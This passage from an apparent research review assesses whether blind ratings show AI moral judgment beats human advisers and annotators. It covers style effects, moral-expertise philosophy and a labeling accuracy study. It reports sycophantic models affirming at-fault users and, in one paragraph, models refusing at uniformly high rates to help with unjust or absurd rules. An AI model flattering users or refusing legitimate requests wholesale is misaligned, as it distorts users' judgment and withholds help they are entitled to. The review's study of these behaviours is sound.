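The larger rise, from 27.4% to 46.8%, is harder to interpret because the question changed along with what people saw. Participants who saw only the letter said whom they would rather ask, while those who saw the replies said which text was more useful. The registered plan was to ask these groups which source they would prefer to follow, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the new wording may account for part of the rise. Answers to such questions can differ widely. In Howe and colleagues' surveys, most participants thought ChatGPT's reply was better, yet most of the same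 people wanted a human to answer their own questions.

Terwiesch stopped reading The Ethicist after the pilot, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026). In the same article, Meincke says that people "no longer have this aversion" once they see the quality of the AI's advice. The experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, because the change of question may explain some of the shift, and the labels still made people less likely to choose the AI after they had read its advice.

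The group that didn't know the sources also provides a larger test of the pilot's result. Its 53.7% is closer to an even split than the 59.6% among the pilot's online participants. The larger group also scored both replies, and the AI led by 0.11 points out of seven, with an interval from 0.01 points behind to 0.24 ahead. These scores are much better evidence of a tie than the experts' answers because they make a meaningful lead for either side unlikely, but they cover only laypeople's impressions of these 20 letters.

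A programming error weakened the experiment by preventing the survey from displaying the attention checks planned after every letter. The only remaining safeguards were the 20-second rule and a question asking participants to write the sum of three and two as a word. Inattentive participants would have pulled all three percentages toward 50%. If a fifth of the answers had been random, for example, the observed 53.7% would mean that attentive participants chose the AI 54.6% of the time. Random clicking could have hidden part of a preference for either adviser, but it could not have created a preference for the AI.

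### Letters on which the AI lost ground

For four of the 20 letters, participants who saw the labeled replies chose the AI less often than those who saw only the letter, and the difference was larger than chance would explain. One letter asked whether people who leave their gear on a beach early in the morning have really claimed the spot. Another asked whether it was wrong to pay admission to a historical site owned by the Sons of Confederate Veterans. If the letters are numbered as in the working paper, the other two came from a department chair who wanted to use ChatGPT for administrative work and a father unsure whether he had paid the right reward for the return of his stolen bike.

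Meincke and colleagues noticed that these letters were less emotional than most of the others, which dealt with matters such as infidelity. Appiah had also told these letter writers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. This explanation is tentative because the researchers looked for a pattern only after seeing the results, and it rests on only four letters. For the letter about ChatGPT, a simpler explanation may be that people were unusually willing to ask an AI about using AI, which left more room for disappointment.

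If abstract advice puts readers off when they want a clear answer, that matters for labeling, because an annotator has to mark a reply as acceptable or unacceptable, not just list the considerations on each side. GPT-4 might do better if asked for a verdict, but these experiments tested only its advice.

In an email exchange with the researchers, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" through its broad training, according to Terwiesch's account in Knowledge at Wharton. Terwiesch agreed. A reply close to the cultural average also has a scoring advantage because, as Terwiesch and Meincke point out, averaging across raters penalizes controversial advice. A reply that half the raters score 7 and half score 1 averages 4, so it ranks below a reply that everyone scores 5, even though the controversial reply might be the one that makes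 a reader see the problem differently. Appiah's column draws complaints from both the left and the right, so he may lose points that a more conventional adviser would keep.

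## How style, length and beliefs about authorship affect the ratings

Readers can rate an answer highly for reasons unrelated to the judgment it contains. The layperson's reply to the daughter, for example, was to tell her brother that the savings are gone, because their mother is afraid of him, and to make sure she isn't alone the next time he asks. A writer could make this reply more popular in several ways without improving the advice:

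- Polishing the prose. Researchers could measure the effect by showing raters the same verdict and reasons in plain and in polished wording.
- Making it longer, for instance by describing the mother's fear three times. To test this, researchers would pad the reply, or trim a longer one, without adding or removing a reason.
- Listing more reasons, whether or not they bear on the decision. Length and tone should then stay the same while the number of reasons varies. Adding some bad reasons would show whether raters weigh reasons or merely count them.
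- Agreeing with the reader. The daughter may already want to lie, and a reply that approves will please her. Researchers could show the same reply to people who hold different views, or to people with and without a stake in the matter.

Raters' beliefs about who wrote a text can also change their ratings, which researchers can test by giving identical text different author labels. Most studies that compare a model's answer with a person's let several of these factors vary at once.

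### Polish and length

In the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer than the students' and read differently. According to the title of *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2025, style made GPT-4 seem morally superior.

The ten original pairs of passages cannot establish this causal claim by themselves. GPT-4's passages differed from the students' in wording, length and choice of reasons, so any of these could explain a rater's preference. Testing the claim would require pairs that give the same reasons in different prose. Even a clear result would only show what makes a passage seem better to raters. A passage can be rated highly because of its style and still contain the better moral reasoning.

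The original ratings only partly fit the claim. GPT-4's lead was widest on intelligence and rationality and absent on compassion, a pattern that formal, analytical prose might produce. But its lead on moral transgressions was about twice its lead on breaches of convention. If style alone explained the ratings, the two leads should have been about equal, unless raters' disagreements about convention obscured the effect.

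Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) came closer to holding content fixed in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, though they used general questions rather than moral ones. They took three datasets in which people had chosen between two chatbot answers and kept only the pairs that software scored as similar in meaning. They then estimated how nine features of style were related to people's choices.

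A one-unit increase in an answer's "information richness" went with 89% higher odds of winning in one dataset and 68% higher odds in another. An 89% increase in the odds turns an even chance into about 65%. Friendlier answers did better in one dataset and more figurative answers in another, but no feature had a reliable effect in all three datasets. This was a preliminary study of existing choices, so some other difference between the answers may explain the pattern. Information richness, which had the largest effect, is also hard to call style, since a richer answer gives the reader more information.

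Length alone does not seem to explain the models' success. Howe and colleagues' participants still preferred ChatGPT when its replies were held to the columnists' length, and GPT-4 matched Appiah when Meincke and colleagues had it imitate the length and layout of his column. Garcia and colleagues found no link between an answer's length and how much people agreed with it. Some of their longer AI answers said little. Asked about leaving a man by the roadside to protect a car's leather seats, davinci-003 gave one reason in three versions, saying that life matters more than possessions, that the man's safety should come before the upholstery, and that saving a life is worth ruining the upholstery.

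Garcia and colleagues also had a GPT-3.5 model rewrite davinci-002's answers to sound more human, with instructions to use simple language, occasional spelling mistakes and no more than 120 characters. They showed the results to 77 new participants, who found the AI answers harder to identify than earlier participants had. The new participants agreed about equally with human and AI answers to the personal dilemmas.

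Garcia and colleagues suggest that linguistic quality had been helping the AI. But davinci-002's lead on these dilemmas was not statistically reliable before the rewriting, so there was little advantage to lose. The rewriting model was supposed to preserve the ideas, but a longer argument cut to 120 characters, or about 20 words, would have lost some of its reasons as well as its style.

### Reasons that readers may not weigh

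A reply with more reasons looks more thoughtful, but the reasons may do little to persuade anyone. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this in one of three experiments on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and altruism. An LLM recommended a choice to participants and gave good reasons, patently absurd reasons or no reasons for it.

Landes and colleagues found that advice with good reasons changed participants' minds no more than a bare recommendation did. Absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. They infer that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. If raters read the same way, they would notice an absurd argument but might not distinguish a passable one from a good one.

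The experiment measured persuasion, which can differ from ratings, as it did in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment. Readers could therefore rate a reply higher for being well argued even if the arguments did not persuade them.

LLMs are also good at giving reasons that sound principled. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted explanations from 13 models using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. Most of each model's explanations fell in the top two stages, a far larger share than for human adults. The mix of stages was also nearly identical across six quite different dilemmas.

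The model appealed to principle in all six cases. These appeals may have suited every case, but their uniformity suggests that they are partly a writing habit, which would appear whether or not the model had worked through the case. A rater who takes them as a sign of careful thought will be impressed either way.

### What raters believe about the author

Garcia and colleagues paid participants a small bonus for each correct guess about whether a person or an AI had written an answer. Participants were right 64% of the time when the AI answers came from davinci-002 and 71% when they came from the newer, stronger davinci-003. They tended to attribute an answer to AI if it was long, had no typos or avoided the first person. They also treated talk of costs and benefits as a sign of AI, although the models were no more willing than the human writers to sacrifice one person for several.

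Participants agreed less with answers they attributed to an AI, regardless of who had written them. Length, typos and first-person wording did not predict agreement with the original answers. Garcia and colleagues conclude that surface features affect agreement through beliefs about the source. In their view, a long, tidy answer makes readers suspect that an AI wrote it, so they are less willing to agree.

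Their experiment is a weak test of this account, which implies only slightly less agreement with long answers overall. If an answer's length led 20 more readers in every 100 to attribute it to an AI, and each of them became 10 percentage points less likely to agree with it, overall agreement would fall by only two points. A study of this size could easily miss that difference. The results therefore fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one in which length has no effect on agreement.

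Participants formed their own beliefs about the author, and their opinion of an answer could also influence those beliefs. Someone who finds an answer repellent may decide that a machine must have written it.

Garcia and colleagues also describe a paradox in which people prefer an AI's answers to hard moral cases while believing that humans wrote the answers they like. They acknowledge that, in the personal dilemmas, the two findings behind this paradox come from different models. Participants reliably preferred the AI's answers only when davinci-003 had written them, and they reliably agreed less with answers they attributed to AI only in the set that included davinci-002's answers.

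Both models are several generations out of date, and Garcia and colleagues say researchers should repeat all the measurements with newer systems. They think the finding most likely to hold is that readers agree less with answers they believe an AI wrote, because it depends more on readers' attitudes than on any particular model.

Experiments that assign the authorship label at random avoid the problem that people's opinion of a text can influence who they think wrote it. Myers and Everett (2025) found that people trusted a human moral adviser more than an AI one even when the advice was identical. Landes and colleagues gave participants advice written by an LLM, telling some that it came from an LLM and others that it came from a human philosopher. Participants trusted the supposed philosopher more, but the advice changed their answers just as much when they thought it came from an LLM.

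In a further experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants dealt with either a competent LLM or one that had just given them inappropriate, rambling advice. The bad advice did not make the LLM's next piece of advice less persuasive. A stated lack of trust is therefore weak evidence about whether people will follow a particular piece of advice.

When readers know that an AI wrote a response, their doubts about AI counteract any advantage it gets from its style. In Meincke and colleagues' experiment, for instance, people chose the AI's advice less often when they could see the sources. Blind rating removes this penalty but not the advantage from style.

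The penalty matters less for preference labels, because an annotator who ranks several replies from the same model has no reason to mark one down because an AI wrote it. Differences in polish, length and flattery can still affect the ranking.

### Flattery

A model can be sycophantic without agreeing with a user's stated opinion. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. For example, if someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts them but still flatters them.

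Cheng and colleagues first measured how common this is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community votes on who was at fault. They chose only posts where the community had blamed the poster. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

The Decoder describes one of the cases, in which someone hung their trash on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park didn't provide bins.

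Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects of flattery. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict like those on the forum, and read a reply that either affirmed their behavior or sided with the community. One, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The other, with 801, varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

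Participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality. An earlier version of the research, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports a difference of 9%, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale, in both the experiment on tone and the live conversations. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

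The advice participants preferred had a worse effect on their judgment, if the community was right about who was at fault. Across the three experiments, flattery left participants 25–62% more convinced that they were in the right and 10–28% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply significantly changed these outcomes. The sycophantic AI was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which anyone judging the conflict would need to do. This is the clearest evidence that replies with worse reasoning can get higher ratings.

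Vanity may be only part of the explanation, since some participants may have sincerely thought they had done nothing wrong and so found the affirming reply more accurate. Asking bystanders to rate the same replies would help separate these explanations. If people rated the affirming reply higher only when it was about them, the difference would measure the effect of flattery more directly.

The distinction matters for the studies in which AI beat students or matched Appiah, because their raters were bystanders. Someone reading about the man who hides his trust fund has no secret of their own to excuse and might even rate a reply lower for indulging him. Flattery is more likely to influence people in live conversations, such as those in Maier and colleagues' experiment, where the AI affirmed people's plans far more often than human advisers did. It is also a risk when developers train models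 on users' ratings, because the rater is often the person the model flattered.

### When style is part of the advice

Removing everything that could count as style would also remove some of what makes advice good. Aharoni and colleagues point out that readers use word choice to infer what a message means, which makes style and content hard to separate. The layperson's two lines leave the daughter to work out why her mother shouldn't be alone with her brother. A third sentence, reminding her that he shouted the last time their mother refused him, would make the reply longer and clearer and give the daughter another reason. Raters would be right to prefer the new version. Tone can matter too, because a daughter who feels accused may stop reading before the useful part.

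How much a model's writing style should count depends on what the model is for. An adviser has to make its reasons understandable to the person who asked, so a model that is rated higher because it explains itself clearly has a real advantage in that role. The same skill may not help a model that labels text. It may only have to mark each item acceptable or unacceptable, and good prose doesn't make those labels more accurate.

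Researchers could estimate how much of a model's lead comes from its writing by swapping the styles. A model would rewrite the layperson's reasons in its own style, and a person would rewrite the model's reasons in plain words, both keeping the original verdict. The model's advantage would lie in the content if raters still preferred its reasons after the swap, and in the writing if they switched to the layperson's. Someone would have to check the rewrites, because a model asked only to improve the wording might also add the missing sentence about the shouting.

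## What a favourable rating can and cannot show about moral judgment

Anyone who cites blind ratings as evidence that AI judges value questions better than people do is relying on an argument like this:

1. Readers prefer the AI's answer to the person's.
2. Readers can recognize better moral judgment, and they prefer the answer that shows it.
3. So the AI has better moral judgment than the person.

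The first premise is true of some comparisons. Readers preferred GPT-4's explanations to the best of those written by a group of students, though they rated its advice about equal to Appiah's. But "prefer" can mean several things. Meincke and colleagues defined the quality of advice as how useful raters found it. A reader can reject a reply's verdict and still find the reply useful because it lists things to think about.

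The second premise need not hold for every reader. Suppose each rater has only a 55% chance of preferring the answer with better judgment. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 raters will prefer the better answer about 84% of the time. But suppose the worse answer has more polished prose, which lowers each rater's chance to 45%. The majority will then be right only about 16% of the time, and adding raters will lower that figure further. Terwiesch similarly told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its ethical advice is good. We can't distinguish these two cases from the ratings alone, because we would need an independent measure of which answer showed better judgment.

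Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the better answer came from better judgment. A model might instead imitate reasoning without understanding it, for example by repeating an argument from its training data that happens to fit the case. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in the *Nature* paper that Joshua May co-wrote, call this the facsimile problem. Imitation that works on familiar cases may fail on unfamiliar ones that nobody checks.

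### Raters are typical people too

Most of the raters in these studies were laypeople working online for pay, as many annotators are. If typical people judge value questions poorly, their preference for AI answers is weak evidence that AI judges well. The evidence is stronger if they judge well, but then there is less reason to replace them. A model that was only as good as they are would still be far cheaper, so the reason to replace them would be price.

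The best reply is that recognizing a good answer can be easier than producing one. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished grid. Similarly, a reader who wouldn't have thought of the danger to the mother when her son asks for money again might see at once that it matters when the layperson's answer mentions it. If moral answers are generally like this, typical people could write poor answers and still rate answers reliably.

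A favourable rating can show good moral judgment when readers can check the answer against the case. They can accept a relevant consideration once someone points it out, and notice a contradiction or a misread fact. For example, by rereading the letter about the secret trust fund, they can catch GPT-4's mistake about why the spouse kept working.

Checking an answer is as hard as finding one when two answers list the same considerations but weigh them differently. One reply to the daughter might put honesty toward her brother first, and another her mother's fear of him. To decide which reply has the balance right, a reader has to weigh honesty against fear, which is the judgment the daughter asked for. There are no rules that settle whether the answer is correct, as there are for a sudoku. Comparing the replies also helps little when both leave out something important, because readers would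 have to think of it themselves. A reader with a stake in the answer may also recognize the better reply but dislike it.

Kilov and colleagues' lay raters, who scored moral philosophers no higher than other laypeople, may have missed differences in quality for reasons like these.

The reply also supports the case against annotators less than it seems to. An annotator who ranks a model's answers has to recognize good answers, not produce them. If recognition is easy enough to make the blind ratings trustworthy, it should make careful annotators' preference labels trustworthy too. The reply therefore supports using AI to write demonstrations, which leading developers already do, more than it supports using AI to choose between answers. The case for replacing the people who rank answers would need evidence that they work under worse conditions than the raters did, or that AI recognizes good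 answers even better than people do.

### Casual raters and a considered answer

Gary Marcus objects to the second premise. He told Scientific American that it was "wrongheaded" to treat crowd workers' average verdict, reached after a casual look, as more reliable than Appiah's. Raters don't need better moral judgment than Appiah to know which reply they find more useful, so the objection doesn't affect the studies' findings about usefulness. But it does undermine any argument from those findings that GPT-4's judgment is as good as Appiah's.

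Meincke and colleagues share part of this concern. They recruited academics and clergy partly because, they write, the lay participants in earlier studies "might miss nuanced ethical issues or subtle flaws in the reasoning of LLMs". Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that the academics and clergy were "probably the gold standard of people who think about ethical problems all the time".

The panel's results partly address Marcus's objection, because its members had relevant experience and still showed no clear preference for Appiah. But the panel was too small to rule out a sizable preference either way, and its members spent a few minutes per letter, which is closer to the casual evaluation Marcus described than to Appiah's "long and earnest thought". In a stronger test, experts would work out their own answer to each letter first, then write down what each reply had overlooked.

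Marcus assumes that Appiah's judgment deserves more weight than a crowd's. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone's moral judgment deserves that kind of weight.

### The case for moral expertise

When Singer (1972) wrote *Moral Experts*, many leading philosophers denied that moral expertise existed. Gilbert Ryle had argued that knowing right from wrong involves caring about the difference, and that people can stop caring about it but can't forget it. He therefore thought that this moral understanding was not really knowledge, and that an honest man was not an expert at anything.

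Singer replied that being honest is often simple but that values can conflict. For example, if a wealthy man overpays you, you might have to choose between telling him and giving the money to famine relief. Caring about doing right is essential but does not settle that choice, and many well-meaning people in history have been misguided.

Singer used the question of whether to eat meat to show what it takes to work out an answer. A person has to gather facts about animals' capacity to suffer, farming methods, human health and the food supply, decide which facts are relevant, combine them with a moral position, and watch for the bias that comes from wanting to eat meat. Singer concluded that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has ample time, can reasonably be expected to reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without that knowledge and time.

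Hagendorff makes a similar argument, that LLMs have read far more than any person, and a hurried annotator is the kind of person Singer expected to do worse. But wide reading helps with only part of the process Singer described. A model might have read every argument about eating meat and still misjudge which facts matter. It has no appetite for meat to bias it, but if it is sycophantic, it is biased toward what the user wants to hear.

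In *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, Lohmar (2021) gives a newer argument for moral expertise. Someone facing a serious moral decision often puts it off to gather facts, consider similar cases, check for self-interest and talk to people they respect. They expect to judge better afterwards, since otherwise the preparation would be pointless. Moral philosophers have done much more of this preparation on moral questions in general, and are also trained in logic and moral theory. Lohmar concludes that moral philosophers are significantly more reliable than the average person.

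If Lohmar is right about preparation, an annotator given ten minutes for a difficult item should judge it better than the same annotator given thirty seconds. Developers could then close part of any gap between models and annotators by paying for more time.

Lohmar also points out that beating the average person may not make someone a moral expert. If most people judged moral questions worse than chance, someone who did only slightly worse than chance would beat them. Lohmar doubts that people are this bad at moral questions. AI labels could likewise be better than annotators' labels and still not be good enough to train on.

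### Disagreement and reasonable answers

Moral philosophers disagree, which makes it hard to tell which of them are reliable. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, cites the philosopher Sarah McGrath's argument that when people disagree with us about a moral question, we may have no more reason to think they are mistaken than to think we are. Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, doubts that moral philosophers are experts because moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know how to use. He does not think disagreement rules out moral expertise.

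Evaluators can avoid this problem by accepting more than one answer. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), counts an answer as reasonable if it is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range. He thinks current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He doesn't base this claim mainly on ratings, because irrelevant features such as length and style often sway raters.

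Some of Lazar's evidence comes from his work with Zhu, in which models and philosophers listed what a good analysis of a case should consider. Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only one side had raised, using 100 cases in which the philosophers seemed to have raised the most points that the models had missed. Even so, 11 models raised 5,748 points that the philosophers had not, and missed 2,542 that the philosophers had raised. That is about five extra points per list from the models and about two from the philosophers.

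The philosophers' lists were also an imperfect answer key. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the criteria in the lists were too specific to meet the benchmark's rules. Rewriting these criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

These results are better evidence about reasons than a reader's preference is, because they concern particular considerations. But, as Zhu and Lazar acknowledge, moral reasoning is not a matter of listing as many considerations as possible. A long list doesn't show which considerations should decide the case. Calling an answer reasonable also doesn't determine what a labeler should do when two reasonable answers conflict, or whose values the label should reflect.

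### How a nonexpert could find an expert

Even if moral experts exist, other people have to identify them. Schmittat and Burgmer point out in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* (2020) that a tennis player wins or loses, and a chemist's experiment succeeds or fails. Hard moral questions have no such results, so it is difficult to check an expert's record, and would-be experts lack feedback to learn from.

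Schmittat and Burgmer studied what laypeople look for in a moral expert. They first asked 47 people what a moral expert is. The most common answer was someone who knows right from wrong, which doesn't explain how to identify such a person. In a later experiment, participants expected moral experts to have a virtuous character more than formal qualifications, but expected the reverse of medical experts. The gap between the two expectations was smaller for moral experts, so people seem to want them to have both.

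Some of the laypeople had suggested judges as moral experts, so Schmittat and Burgmer also surveyed civil and criminal-law judges. The judges did not see themselves as having the qualities that laypeople associated with moral experts and did not believe strongly in moral expertise.

The qualities laypeople expect in a moral expert may not be the ones that make someone an expert. In *Objectivity and Moral Expertise*, McConnell (1984) considered knowledge of general moral principles essential to moral expertise and argued that a person could have that knowledge without being good. He allowed that a good person might notice things others miss, such as when a remark will insult someone.

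Blind rating hides the author's qualifications and how the author treats people. When Aharoni and colleagues asked which responder was more virtuous, raters had to infer character from a few sentences about why an act was wrong. This is a poor way to find a virtuous adviser, because an inconsiderate person or model can still write considerately.

### Asking an expert and deferring to one

McConnell opens with Russell McIntyre, a bioethics specialist who wore a beeper so that doctors could reach him with urgent moral questions. McIntyre thought that the doctor, the patient and the family should make the final decision, but that in gray areas it was best to consult an expert. McConnell goes further and argues that people can be required to seek a moral expert's advice.

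Asking for advice does not commit anyone to following it. Lohmar notes that a person can treat an expert's view as evidence and weigh it against their own reasons. He thinks that learning that an expert disagrees should at least make a person reconsider.

The philosopher Alison Hills, whose work Richter discusses, distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. If the daughter lies or refuses to lie only because a chatbot told her to, she may do the right thing without understanding why it is right. She would then be poorly prepared for a slightly different problem. Richter adds that people should not easily defer to AI on moral judgments because an AI system can't bear responsibility for them.

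These objections are weaker when applied to AI labels. A developer who trains a model on other people's preference labels already defers to annotators, who often record a verdict without giving reasons. The developer also remains responsible for the finished model, whoever supplied the labels. A developer could reduce the problem by asking labelers, human or AI, for their reasons as well as their verdicts and checking a sample of both.

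### Talking about right action and acting rightly

Some philosophers think a Moral Turing Test could show that an AI acts morally, and not only that it gives good moral answers. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn (2024) defends it as a good sufficiency test, meaning that passing would be enough to show this. Failing would not show that an AI doesn't act morally, since a machine could fail by behaving noticeably better than people. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot published a reply in 2024, and Bohn responded with *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

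Even if Bohn is right about the test, GPT-4 passed only the comparative version in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, and only on short written explanations.

Thomas and Hussain object that calling an action right is different from performing it. They point out that one of them could type that it is right to help people in need and never help anyone. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, also consider the test insufficient. They would rather verify a system's decisions, which requires a transparent design that explicitly represents how the system applies norms. LLMs lack this design, and the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its verdict.

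Thomas and Hussain's objection matters less for labeling than for other uses of AI. An annotator's job is to say whether something is acceptable, so a test of what a model says about actions is close to a test of how well it would do that job. The objection matters more once a model trained on those labels starts to act for people.

Lazar makes a similar distinction between analytical competence, which is recognizing and understanding reasons, and practical competence, which is being disposed to act on them. He describes an experiment where users asked models for help getting around rules. In some cases the rules were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and in others the model had good reason to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all cases, while Claude and Gemini distinguished better between them. Lazar blames the models' training rather than a limit on their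 abilities. A model might therefore explain well why a rule has no authority and still refuse to help someone get around it.

The table sets out five conclusions that people might draw from high ratings, with better ways to test each.

| Conclusion | Do high ratings support it? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People find the answer acceptable. | Yes, if the study asked about acceptability, but only for people like the raters. | Ratings from the people whom the answer will affect |
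| The answer is persuasive. | Weakly. People can call advice convincing without acting on it. | Opinions or choices with and without the advice |
| The reasons are good. | Partly. Readers can check the reasons in front of them but may overlook missing ones. | Experts' written assessments, including of answers with deliberate flaws |
| The verdict is correct. | Only if there is separate evidence that the raters judge such cases well. | Cases where experts agree after working independently |
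| The model will act rightly. | No. Raters see what it writes about actions, not what it does. | Its behavior in realistic tasks, including when instructions conflict |

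## Scoring models and annotators on the same moral labels

Researchers can also give people and models the same texts to label and count the mistakes each group makes. This test is closer to an annotator's job than a blind rating is, but someone has to decide which labels are mistakes.

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Maciej Skorski and Alina Landowska ran a large test of this kind. They used psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs, called foundations: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. The labeler marks which foundations a text expresses, which can be several or none. For example, a post saying that everyone deserves equal access to healthcare expresses fairness, and one telling people to respect their elders expresses authority.

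The human labels came from three existing collections.

| Texts | Annotators | Annotations | Annotations per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,686 tweets | 23 trained annotators | 128,454 | 3.8 |
| 17,885 Reddit comments | 6 trained coders | 61,226 | 3.4 |
| 54,867 news passages | 654 crowdworkers | 73,001 | 1.3 |

On tweets and Reddit comments, the models were therefore compared with people who had learned the task. The crowdworkers agreed with one another less than these people did. The reported agreement scores imply that a pair of crowdworkers gave the same answer about care roughly two-thirds of the time, compared with five-sixths for a pair of Reddit coders.

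The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which newer systems have since overtaken. Each received one text at a time, with a short prompt that named the five foundations and asked for a true or false answer on each. Skorski and Landowska deliberately left out anything that might push the models toward flagging foundations more or less often.

### Estimating the truth from conflicting labels

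These texts have no answer key, only the annotators' conflicting labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses the same problem in medical records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response is unavailable. Its method estimates the true labels together with an error table for each annotator, which records how often the annotator catches true cases and how often they wrongly flag other texts.

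*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the calculation as two alternating steps, which need a starting guess:

1. Start with a provisional answer for each text, such as the share of its annotators who flagged it.
2. Treat those answers as the truth, and work out each annotator's error table and how common true cases are.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability that each text is a true case.
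4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The formula for step 3 is

Pr(zᵢ = k) ∝ πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ).

Here zᵢ is the true label of text i, k is a possible label, and πₖ is the share of all texts with label k. Annotator j gave text i the label yᵢⱼ, and θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) is the chance that this annotator gives that label when the true label is k. The formula multiplies the share of texts with a label by each annotator's chance of answering as they did if that label were true. It does this for "expressed" and "not expressed", then scales the two results to add up to 1.

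Suppose that 20% of comments express authority. Ana catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Ben and Carl each catch only 50% and wrongly flag 10%. Ana flags a new comment, while Ben and Carl pass over it:

- Expressed: 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.0450
- Not expressed: 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0324

The probability that the comment expresses authority is 0.0450 / (0.0450 + 0.0324), or 58%. A majority vote would have labeled it as not expressing authority. Ana's flag outweighs the lack of flags from Ben and Carl because she rarely flags a comment wrongly, while they miss half of all true cases. The next round of step 2 counts this comment as 0.58 of a case that Ben and Carl missed.

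Skorski and Landowska used a version of this method that makes a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. Without an assumption like this, the data would fit equally well if every "yes" meant "no". They added each model as one more annotator, with its own error table like the other annotators.

### How the models ranked

They ranked annotators and models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true cases flagged and the share of non-cases left unflagged. Someone who never flags anything scores 50%, however rare true cases are. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. The table gives the range across the three models and, in the first three rows, across the five foundations.

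| Texts and label | Average annotator | Models | Models' percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, single foundations | 67–75% | 76–90% | 63–100 |
| Reddit, single foundations | 69–76% | 72–91% | 43–100 |
| News, single foundations | 62–64% | 72–89% | 75–98 |
| Tweets, any moral content | 72% | 68–77% | 42–54 |
| Reddit, any moral content | 75% | 62–74% | 14–57 |

The models did better mostly because they missed fewer true cases, 19.4% on average compared with 52.7% for people. They also raised more false alarms, wrongly flagging 16.1% of non-cases compared with 10.1% for people. The average annotator can miss more than half of the true cases, even though annotators' labels define them, because a text can count as a true case when most people passed over it, as with Ana's comment.

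The models did much worse at recognizing whether a text had any moral content at all. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick were at the 14th percentile on Reddit, below all six coders, and no model got far above the middle on tweets. (The table omits this label for news because the crowdworkers' data recorded only the foundations they found, which makes it impossible to tell a text without moral content from an unlabeled one.)

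False alarms probably explain part of this weakness. A text counts as having moral content if the labeler marks any of the five foundations, so a labeler has five chances to flag a neutral text by mistake. Claude's false-alarm rates on Reddit ranged from 9.5% for sanctity to 27.2% for fairness. If mistakes were independent, a neutral comment would have a 63% chance of at least one wrong mark at those rates, compared with 26% at the average coder's rates. The real figures are likely lower because mistakes cluster on the same texts. False alarms can't explain all of the weakness, since Claude had more of them than DeepSeek-V3 on four of the five foundations and still did better on the combined label.

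### A higher score with more mistakes

On Reddit, the average coder missed 56.5% of the comments that expressed authority and wrongly flagged 5.3% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4 missed only 16.5% but wrongly flagged 17.2%. Claude therefore has much the better balanced accuracy, at 83% to 69%. But suppose that only 100 comments in every 1,000 express authority:

| Per 1,000 comments | Average coder | Claude Sonnet 4 |
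|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 56.5 | 16.5 |
| False alarms | 47.7 | 154.8 |
| Total errors | 104.2 | 171.3 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 48% | 35% |

Claude makes about 67 more mistakes than the coder, and roughly two in three of its flags are wrong. If 300 comments in 1,000 expressed authority, Claude would make about 170 mistakes and the coder 207. Claude makes fewer mistakes than the coder once more than about 23% of comments express authority.

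Balanced accuracy doesn't show this because it gives true cases and non-cases equal weight, however many there are of each. When one comment in ten is a true case, one miss lowers the score as much as nine false alarms. A developer might weigh the two errors differently. In the example, Claude misses 40 fewer true cases but raises 107 more false alarms, so its labels are better only if a miss does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm.

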